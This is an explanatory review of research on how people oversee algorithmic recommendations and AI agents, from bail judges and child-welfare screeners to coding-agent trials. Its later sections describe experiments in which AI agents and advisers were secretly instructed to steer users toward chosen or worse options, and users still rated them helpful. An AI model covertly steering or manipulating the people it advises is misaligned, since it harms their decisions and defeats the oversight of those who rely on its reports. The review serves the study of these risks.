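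Random assignment of cases gives researchers a way to estimate what would have happened under a different decision. If every judge sees a similar mix of defendants, researchers can use a lenient judge's records to see what happens to people whom a strict judge would have detained. Other researchers compare people who score just above and just below the cut-off where a recommendation changes, because they are otherwise nearly alike. A few have used faults that made a system display the wrong score. Cut-offs and faults mostly show whether an output changed the decision. To learn whether an override improved the outcome, researchers still need a way to estimate what would have happened without it.

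### Bail judges and a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how often 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States departed from an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone with the top score for new-arrest risk, about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they departed from its recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases.

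A judge may depart from the algorithm only because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers. To separate this from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct here means missing court or getting arrested again, and the rate covers released defendants only. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 85% who had the lowest scores. Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved:

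1. They took all defendants below a given score and worked out, for each judge, what share she released and how many of those went on to misconduct.
2. They drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if a judge had released the whole group.
3. They repeated this for a range of scores, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

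Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The second figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

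The judges as a group were poor at choosing whom to detain, but it is less clear whether they did worse than chance. They released 83% of defendants, who had a misconduct rate of 15.9%. The estimated rate if judges had released everyone is 14.7%. If both figures are right, the detained defendants would have had a rate of only about 9%, so the judges were detaining the safer defendants. But if the 14.7% estimate is just one percentage point too low, which is well within its margin of error, the two groups were about equally risky.

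The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be elsewhere. Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violent crimes.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify exactly which ones, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups by how likely each was to do worse than the algorithm. Their "high-skill" group is defined generously, as every judge for whom that probability is below 90%. Even so, its members' misconduct rates averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' averaged 3.5 points above. Sorting by noisy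 estimates tends to exaggerate such gaps, but the differences were not just luck, because performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half fairly well.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, political party and legal training did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

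To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions using only the facts that the algorithm also had. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have had nearly the same results, slightly worse than the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions had better results than their predicted ones, while the other judges' had worse results. The difference therefore seems to come from how judges used facts that the algorithm did not have.

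Most of those facts were on a report that every judge received, and judges generally used it to decide before the hearing. The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicts misconduct. They were more willing to release people whom the report described as a threat to others, although that description does predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

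A person without a telephone may look like someone who won't turn up, just as a graduate looks like someone who will find work.

The weaker judges also reacted to news unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

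### When judges want something else

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep those with low scores out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people on either side of the cut-off. Those who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to jail were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score influenced judges, but they had aims besides accuracy and followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

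The risk score did not clearly reduce reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less over time. One reason is that judges kept showing leniency to young defendants. Youth is among the best predictors of new crimes, so young defendants had high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Use of the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 percentage points.

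A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree that he will probably reoffend, so her decision is not necessarily a prediction error. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac present such departures as a sign that judges have "alternative objectives". They estimate that if judges had strictly followed the algorithm, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants.

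This defence does not apply to every departure. In the courts where the score had the most influence, the sentencing gap between black and white defendants widened, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores, which looks like selective adherence. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the gap grew, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences.

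### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can also change a judge's decision without changing her beliefs. Judges in Kentucky had long seen whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they not demand money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. The law added this recommendation without changing how risk was calculated.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required their use. To account for this, she examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changed but the recommendation did not. She concluded that judges had already been using the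 levels in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the high-risk boundary.

Albright explains this in terms of blame. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when the judge is lenient and something goes wrong. Albright told McKay that once the law was in place, some of the blame for a lenient decision could go to the legislature.

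The data fit this explanation, but judges may simply have learned what the legislature wanted and complied. Stevenson and Doleac report a similar puzzle from Virginia, where a separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences fell overall. They suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield". Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended.

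Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Detention would have been the politically safe choice before an election even without an algorithm, so this is weak evidence that judges follow algorithms to protect themselves from blame. It does show that a judge can agree with an algorithm more often without trusting it more.

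### Call screeners and a faulty score

The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides the best evidence that working reviewers can catch wrong outputs. Screeners decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score for each call, from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, their computers displayed "mandatory screen-in", and a screener who wanted to drop the case needed a supervisor's approval.

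For more than a year, a fault fed the model wrong inputs in some cases, often zero in place of the recorded value. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close. Screeners seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were mostly well founded, as investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families and for only 15% of the others.

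Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the "mandatory" labels that the fault had produced, compared with 34% of all "mandatory" labels. This is better than chance, and impressive given that each override needed a supervisor's approval, but more than half of the false labels still led to an investigation. Below the top scores, screeners treated exaggerated scores much like accurate ones.

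The screeners had heard the call and had learned the job before the score was introduced. They could also open the records that supplied the model's inputs, which still held the correct information. They could therefore quickly find evidence that a score was wrong, though nothing on the screen prompted them to look for it. The display showed only the score, without its inputs. The researchers suggest that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, or might have discouraged screeners from opening the records at all.

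The study's benchmark limits what it can show. It treats as correct the score the same model would have given with the right inputs. Screeners who agreed with that score were catching bad data, which is easier than noticing when a model with the right data misjudges a family. Screeners who paid little attention to the score they were shown and relied on the records would also have looked as if they were correcting it.

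After the tool arrived, screeners investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, up from 58%. They investigated these cases about equally often whether the displayed score was right or more than 12 points too low. The displayed score therefore can't easily explain why investigations increased among cases whose scores were much too low. Perhaps the tool's arrival made screeners read the records more carefully, or something else in the office changed.

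### Caseworkers and loan officers

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) applies the bail study's method to the Swedish employment service. The service's algorithm predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends a support programme for those with the worst prospects. Jobseekers book a time for their first remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get, so the assignment is close to random.

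If caseworkers assigned programmes well, the jobseekers they left to search alone would be those who could manage without help. The employment rate in this group was 1.3 percentage points lower than in the group the algorithm would have left to search alone, with the same share of jobseekers assigned to programmes. Only about 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm by this measure. Jobseekers whose caseworkers deviated from the algorithm more often also had lower employment overall, so the deviations don't seem to have given programme places to the people who would gain most from them.

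Rambjer thinks that poor prediction explains only part of the shortfall and that other aims must account for much of it. Caseworkers had to record a reason for departing from a programme recommendation, and the jobseekers for whom they cited good prospects did better than a random selection would have. This evidence is not enough to support her conclusion, because a caseworker can predict better than chance and still predict worse than the algorithm.

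Other aims may well have played a part, though. The algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers reduced the imbalance by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes, but employment among the Swedish-born then fell, while immigrants' employment stayed the same. This suggests that the programmes did not suit the extra people sent to them.

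Chen and colleagues' study of a Chinese small-business lender gives a more favourable picture of discretion. The lender let an AI make loan decisions alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back, partly to reach clients about whom formal records held little information. An officer received the AI's recommendation, spoke to the applicant online for about half an hour, and set the final terms. Loans approved in 2024 earned a higher average profit on the officers' terms than the researchers calculated they would have earned on the AI's.

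The officers added more profit when they wrote in their notes about things such as a family's willingness to help or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when they asked for financial information that the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues treat such requests as a sign of algorithm aversion, but the requests could also lead an officer to count the same evidence twice.

Officers also added less when the borrower came from their own home town, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well. After that, these conflicts of interest did less damage and the soft information became more valuable, but the losses from aversion and fatigue grew.

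All these effects are modest. Each sign of soft information was associated with a gain of about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount lent. The profit on the AI's terms is hypothetical. The study covers only approved loans, so its figures leave out any loss from officers turning away good customers.

### Radiologists who questioned the tool

Records show what reviewers decided but rarely how they got there. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied this directly in a major American hospital, in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). They followed radiologists in three departments, who used AI tools to detect breast cancer, detect lung cancer or estimate the age of a child's bones.

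In all three departments, the tool often contradicted the radiologist's first judgement and gave no reasons, which made radiologists less certain. Radiologists in two departments did not work the tool's results into their final judgements, while those in the third did so consistently. When the tool contradicted them, they tried to relate its finding to their own reading by asking what it might have detected and whether that changed the diagnosis.

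These radiologists had no more access to the tool's reasoning than the others did, so they had to work out a possible reason from the image, which takes time that a busy department may not have. The researchers studied how people worked and did not measure whether the diagnoses were right. Radiologists who look for a reason behind every finding might also talk themselves into accepting some false ones. Still, going back to the image gives a reviewer a chance to find out who is wrong, unlike ignoring the tool or obeying it.

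### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax agency used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials doing these checks received no information about why an application had scored high.

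The official who nominally reviewed a file opened it knowing only that the family was suspect. The agency read the law strictly, so a small error, such as a missing signature, could oblige parents to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, many of whom had done nothing wrong.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an example of selective adherence. It may be, but showing this would require evidence that officials trusted a high score more when the family had a foreign background. Even if officials treated every flagged family equally harshly, the same pattern of harm could arise because the model flagged more families with a foreign background.

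The model was only one cause. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because the parents used the same childcare agency, and the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. Families could file an objection with an official and then appeal to a judge, but the people who could have stopped an unjust decision were all applying the same strict rule. The formal checks gave what Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls "a false sense of security".

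### When the algorithm reviews the person

In professional tennis, the roles were reversed, and an automated system reviewed human decisions. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would show where the ball had landed. If the system contradicted the official, the call changed in front of the whole stadium. The cameras recorded every ball, including at some tournaments where players could not yet challenge, so outcomes are known for unchallenged calls too.

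*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares 109 matches without review to 589 with it. The table shows mistakes per 100 calls on balls that landed within 10 centimetres of a line.

| | Ball out, called "in" | Ball in, called "out" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without review | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistakes with review, before any challenge | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 |
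| Left standing | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Officials made slightly fewer mistakes overall when a machine could correct them, though the drop could be due to chance after adjusting for differences between the matches. The kind of mistake changed more clearly. The rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed no more than 2 centimetres outside the line, while the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls equally close on the inside.

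Almog and colleagues attribute this to what happens after a reversal. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the ball was out and the point is usually over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and players may dispute that decision. Officials seem to have leaned towards calling balls "in" because a wrong "in" call was less awkward to have exposed. Within a match, they also became more likely to call close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye had overturned an "out" call.

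The tournaments did not introduce review at random. When the researchers looked only at events they observed both with and without review, the shift was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant. The pattern within matches makes their explanation more believable but doesn't prove it.

The results also show why an organisation can't work out the value of a check by applying it to old decisions. Applying the same correction rates to the mistakes officials made without review would leave 10.2 mistakes per 100 close calls. The actual number with review was 9.0, because officials had changed how they called. If a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, that change would make review worth less than the old decisions suggest.

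Even a nearly perfect reviewer corrected only about 28% of the mistakes, because it acted only when a player asked. A human reviewer who sees only flagged or disputed cases likewise cannot correct mistakes in the rest.

### Telling useful discretion from harmful discretion

An organisation can't identify good reviewers by how often they override the algorithm, since the better and worse bail judges did so equally often. Giving reviewers information that the algorithm lacks isn't enough either. All the bail judges had the same report, and for most of them, using the extra facts in it made their decisions worse.

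When discretion helped, reviewers usually relied on a fact about the case that bore directly on the prediction. The screeners could see that a family's history was not zero, and a loan officer could learn why a borrower had been in court. A missing telephone number is also a fact about a case, but it matters only if a general belief about people without telephones is true. The organisation can test that belief on past cases, which a single reviewer mostly can't do.

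Reviewers' incentives also affect their decisions. A judge who fears bad press may detain someone she thinks is safe, and a loan officer who is behind on approvals may lend to someone he doubts will repay. Changing what the organisation rewards might correct such decisions, as it partly did at the Chinese lender, but better information about the case would not.

An organisation also has to decide what it wants before it can count any override as a mistake. Virginia's legislature could have specified whether youth should shorten a sentence despite a high risk score. Without such a rule, judges decided for themselves, and no one can tell from the records whether they decided well.

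Much of this is easy to find out. The Swedish service already assigns cases almost at random and requires caseworkers to give a reason when they depart from a recommended programme. An agency that did both could check which reasons tend to precede good decisions and share the results with its reviewers.

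## Trials with AI agents that argue for their choices

A risk score gives the reviewer one output to accept or change, while an AI agent does much more of the work. If an employment service asks whether a training course helped jobseekers, an agent can choose what to measure, write the code, run the analysis and recommend a policy. When the reviewer questions a step, the agent gives reasons for it, but these may not be why it chose that step.

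Many of an agent's choices also have no single right answer. An analyst could defensibly count a jobseeker as employed after one day of work or after six months. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, point out that research on over-reliance normally assumes a right answer. Without one, nobody can sort overrides into justified and unjustified. Their trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026, instead measured how much analysts' choices depended on what their agent happened to favour.

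### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the usual assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% but had not said how to measure productivity.

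The analysts had to make four decisions before they could recommend anything.

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time at enrolled farms, set against changes at other farms | Direct comparison of farms, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members |
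| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |

Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese article on the trial. The choices could therefore determine whether the service met the board's target.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Another coin flip set its preference on the final recommendation. None of the analysts knew or guessed this.

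On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent's preference had made no difference. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The analysts who had already taken a side were closest to epistemic conflict. When the agent opposed them, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. This is strong evidence that the agent could change a stated view, but the size of the effect is uncertain. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that the agent gave its opinion first in 77% of decisions. That leaves about 46 of the 200 decisions in which the analyst could have spoken first, so the estimate probably rests on a few dozen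 cases.

More often, there was no visible conflict. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option. Many of the analysts may not have had a view of their own.

People who judged faces after a one-line recommendation usually left their estimates unchanged, while most of the analysts whose agent disagreed with them gave in. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether the agent's arguments caused this difference. A group whose agent named an option without defending it would have helped separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hearing any preference at all.

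The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend the policy the agent favoured, but this could be chance (p = 0.069). Most of the agent's influence may have come earlier, through the analytical decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

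### What the analysts said afterwards

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These figures don't show that the analysts were deceiving themselves. People justifying a statistical method normally give reasons for it without saying where they first heard those reasons. An analyst who would have chosen yield per hectare anyway may also have borrowed the agent's wording because it was good. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or the analysts just went along with it.

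People's answers about how much they relied on an AI agent are still a poor record of what influenced their work. The Transmitter describes a similar result from an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. Estate agents' valuations followed the false prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted the influence and most of the estate agents denied it. An organisation that asks its analysts about their reliance may get answers that are sincere but wrong.

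### How far to trust the trial

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so it protects less well against picking whichever analysis gives the best result. The 72-point effect is far too large to depend on the choice of statistical test, but the late registration is more of a concern for the borderline results.

The trial was also small, with 50 people, one task and synthetic data. The analysts had passed a test on causal inference but were new to farming, and just under a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

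Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Roughly six of their 11 analyses (55%) had serious flaws, compared with roughly three of 50 (6%) for those who used the agent, and they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. This isn't strong evidence for using the agent, because the group without AI was small. Its members also chose to work that way, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort, and their decisions don't show what the other 50 would have decided alone. The main result doesn't have this self-selection problem, because it compares analysts whose agents had randomly assigned preferences.

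An ordinary agent has no hidden instruction to take a side, so it might present the alternatives more fairly, but it probably wouldn't be neutral. When the researchers assigned the agent no preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

### Whether following a defensible argument is a failure

Choosing the agent's option was never an error, because the researchers had picked decisions where both options were defensible. If an analyst had no opinion on how to weight the farms, a sound argument for one method was a good reason to use it. Rejecting the argument because it came from an agent would have been a kind of algorithm aversion. The analyst could also spend the time saved on checking the code, which can be clearly right or wrong.

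But the choice between the two measures of productivity also depended on the cooperative's priorities. A cooperative short of land may care more about yield per hectare, while one short of money may care more about costs. The analyst could have asked the board what the cooperative needed or thought about it herself. If she took whichever measure the agent defended, her choice depended on a coin flip rather than on those priorities.

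Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, warns that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. He would want to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. That seems like the right standard. Suppose one set of choices shows a gain of 5% and another, equally defensible, shows 1%. An analyst who reports only the 5% fails the board, with or without an agent, even if every line of code is correct. An agent makes the omission easier because it gives her a complete case for one set of choices before she has thought of the other.

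The harm grows when many analysts use the same agent. Suppose that, without an agent, analysts would split evenly and independently on each of the four decisions. Two analysts would then make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both used an agent with the same preferences and each followed it 86% of the time, the figure would rise to about 33%. A board might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when much of it came from the agent. The researchers warn of such false consensus, including in AI safety research.

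The trial did not test how analysts would respond if the agent argued for something indefensible. The closest test was whether they would recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate of the gain. The agent's preference raised the share who did so by an estimated 23 percentage points, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Analysts who defer on a matter of taste might still resist a plain mistake, and testing this requires cases where one option is worse.

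### Advisers with a hidden objective

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues built such cases for an experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment. The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser for at least ten turns.

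Some participants had a neutral adviser. Others had one whose instructions gave it a hidden objective, scored at 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and nothing for the best. A third adviser had the same objective and a set of established influence tactics.

The advisers with a hidden objective made participants' odds of preferring a worse option roughly 5 to 8 times as high. Multiplying the odds by 5 would raise a 20% chance to about 56%. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones.

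Most participants called the two misaligned advisers helpful, even though they gave bad advice. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% did so, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. A company that monitored its advisers through user ratings might miss the problem. Some participants did say, without being asked, that they suspected an ulterior motive.

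The influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, reported that they did in the financial decisions, so this finding is less settled than the main one. The preprint suggests that people were easier to steer in financial decisions because they expect AI to be objective about numbers, while they rely on intuition in emotional decisions. If so, a firm prior belief gave them some protection.

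This experiment is a better test of error detection than the coin flips, because following the adviser led to a worse choice. It is weaker evidence about professional oversight, because the participants had no duty to check anything, the decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers judged which choice was best. Their judgement is easier to accept about a fitness tracker than about a quarrel.

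Convincing advice doesn't always change what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody, then decide with real money at stake. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups. People may have firmer views about giving away money than about weighting farms. The advice may also have raised some donations and lowered others, which could leave the average unchanged.

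People may even welcome an adviser that contradicts them if it starts from what they care about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice on dilemmas and favoured an adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended a different decision from the one those values suggested. The researchers recorded which adviser people chose, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Still, a reviewer is less likely to feel a conflict with an agent that argues from her own premises, and she may have less reason to look for a flaw in its argument.

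### Professionals and a hidden flaw

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company use a coding agent on a task with a serious trap. The participants thought aloud as they worked. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave. The company had used the same task in hiring and had given applicants several days to do it.

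The data did not record who had left, as the written instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same features it then used for prediction, an error known as label leakage. For example, if the agent marks everyone who works under 30 hours a week as likely to leave and then predicts that mark from hours worked, the model will look nearly perfect but provide no information about who leaves.

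Fifteen participants produced a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who built them noticed. Only two participants in the whole study spotted or deliberately avoided the leak, and both were experienced data scientists. But expertise did not reliably prevent the mistake, since four of the six experts who built a model missed it, as did seven of the nine novices. An accuracy above 90% should have made people suspicious, because the data did not record who left. It was what Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call an undercutting defeater, but it looked like a sign of success.

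How participants worked seemed to matter as much as what they knew. On questions about what their model did, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the task to several subagents and ran out of time before reading the result. Participants who kept more of the decisions understood their work better (rank correlation of 0.73) but finished less of it (−0.59). Two designers handed in complete notebooks but could not answer any of the questions about them.

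Reading alone didn't help much. One designer kept reading the agent's output even though she admitted she could not "really pick out issues" in it. Two participants asked the agent to check itself, but neither found the leak. The researchers used a language model to help grade the notebooks and corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on whether the notebook's model was valid. The grading model sometimes missed the leak too, so a second AI is a weak check on errors it shares with the first.

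People who trusted AI more finished the session more confident in their output, but their output was no better. Novices also tended to overestimate their own involvement. Before the session, seven of the twelve had described themselves as more hands-on than the researchers judged them to be, and none had described themselves as less hands-on. They were describing their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap.

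Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses, which is fair because the study had only 20 participants, all from one company, who rated their own expertise. They had half an hour, so they had to choose between finishing the task and understanding it. More of the experts might have found the leak if they'd had a day, but employers don't always allow that much time.

### How developers oversee agents

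Software developers have more practice overseeing AI agents than most people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Nearly all used coding agents several times a week, and most had at least seven years' programming experience.

The developers began overseeing the agent before it produced any output to accept or reject. They configured it to limit what it could do and worked out a plan with it before it wrote code. They then monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. Early control is attractive for judgement calls because a developer who settles the design while planning doesn't have to discover later, in thousands of lines of finished code, that the agent chose a different one. Planning also gives her a view of her own to compare with the result, unless the plan was simply the agent's proposal.

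The developers found agent-written code hard to review, so they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Although a failed test is good evidence of a mistake, passing a test proves only that the code does what the test checks, and a test that the agent wrote may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers as aiming for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That can be a sensible policy when mistakes are easy to undo.

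Interviews can't measure how many errors people miss because of these habits. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the study deliberately recruited heavy users. Less experienced people would probably find the work harder.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill to oversee them

All of these studies lasted a few hours at most per person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the long-term prospect is worse, because using agents weakens the abilities people need for oversight. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, but the operator must still handle the rare, difficult cases for which she most needs practice.

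Their argument is roughly that an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for approval, so the reviewer gets tired and approves without looking closely. On this account, because she no longer does the underlying work, she gradually loses her understanding of what the system is doing and the expertise to judge it. If developers then count her approvals as successes when they train the next version, they may reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even less likely.

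The evidence cited for these steps varies in quality. For loss of skill, it includes a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies at several centres after exposure to AI. The study is directly relevant because it concerns practising professionals, but it was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Brain recordings also showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that may only mean the writers were doing less of the work, and it doesn't establish a lasting loss. The evidence for loss of attention is older and stronger, and includes research from the 1990s on operators who struggled to take over after passive monitoring. Much of the evidence cited about agents in particular consists of interviews and personal accounts. The training loop is a plausible risk, but it is not claimed to have been observed.

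There is decent evidence that people check work less carefully when a capable system does it, and some evidence that professionals lose skills they stop using. Nobody seems to have tracked overseers of AI agents over months to measure whether they get worse at catching errors. They might get better in some respects, as they learn where a particular agent tends to fail.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because a tired reviewer won't read them closely and because explanations can be wrong or can anchor her judgement. Finally, they reject the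 view that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the same tired reviewers.

Proposed remedies include regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and barring people from approving output when they benefit from its approval. The most useful for measurement is the canary, a known error that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of threats into baggage scans. Canaries would show directly what share of wrong outputs a reviewer overrides, though the organisation would also need to count the correct outputs the reviewer rejects.

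A canary can't test a judgement call, because neither option is an error. An organisation could instead adapt the coin flip by giving two analysts the same question, telling them openly that their agents will argue for opposite options, and comparing their conclusions. If the conclusions differ, whoever has to act on them will at least know that the answer depends on a choice somebody still has to make.

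## What meaningful human control requires, in philosophy and in law

Each analyst in Anthropic's trial approved every choice in her analysis, but a coin flip largely determined those choices. Whether she controlled the analysis depends on what control requires beyond her approval.

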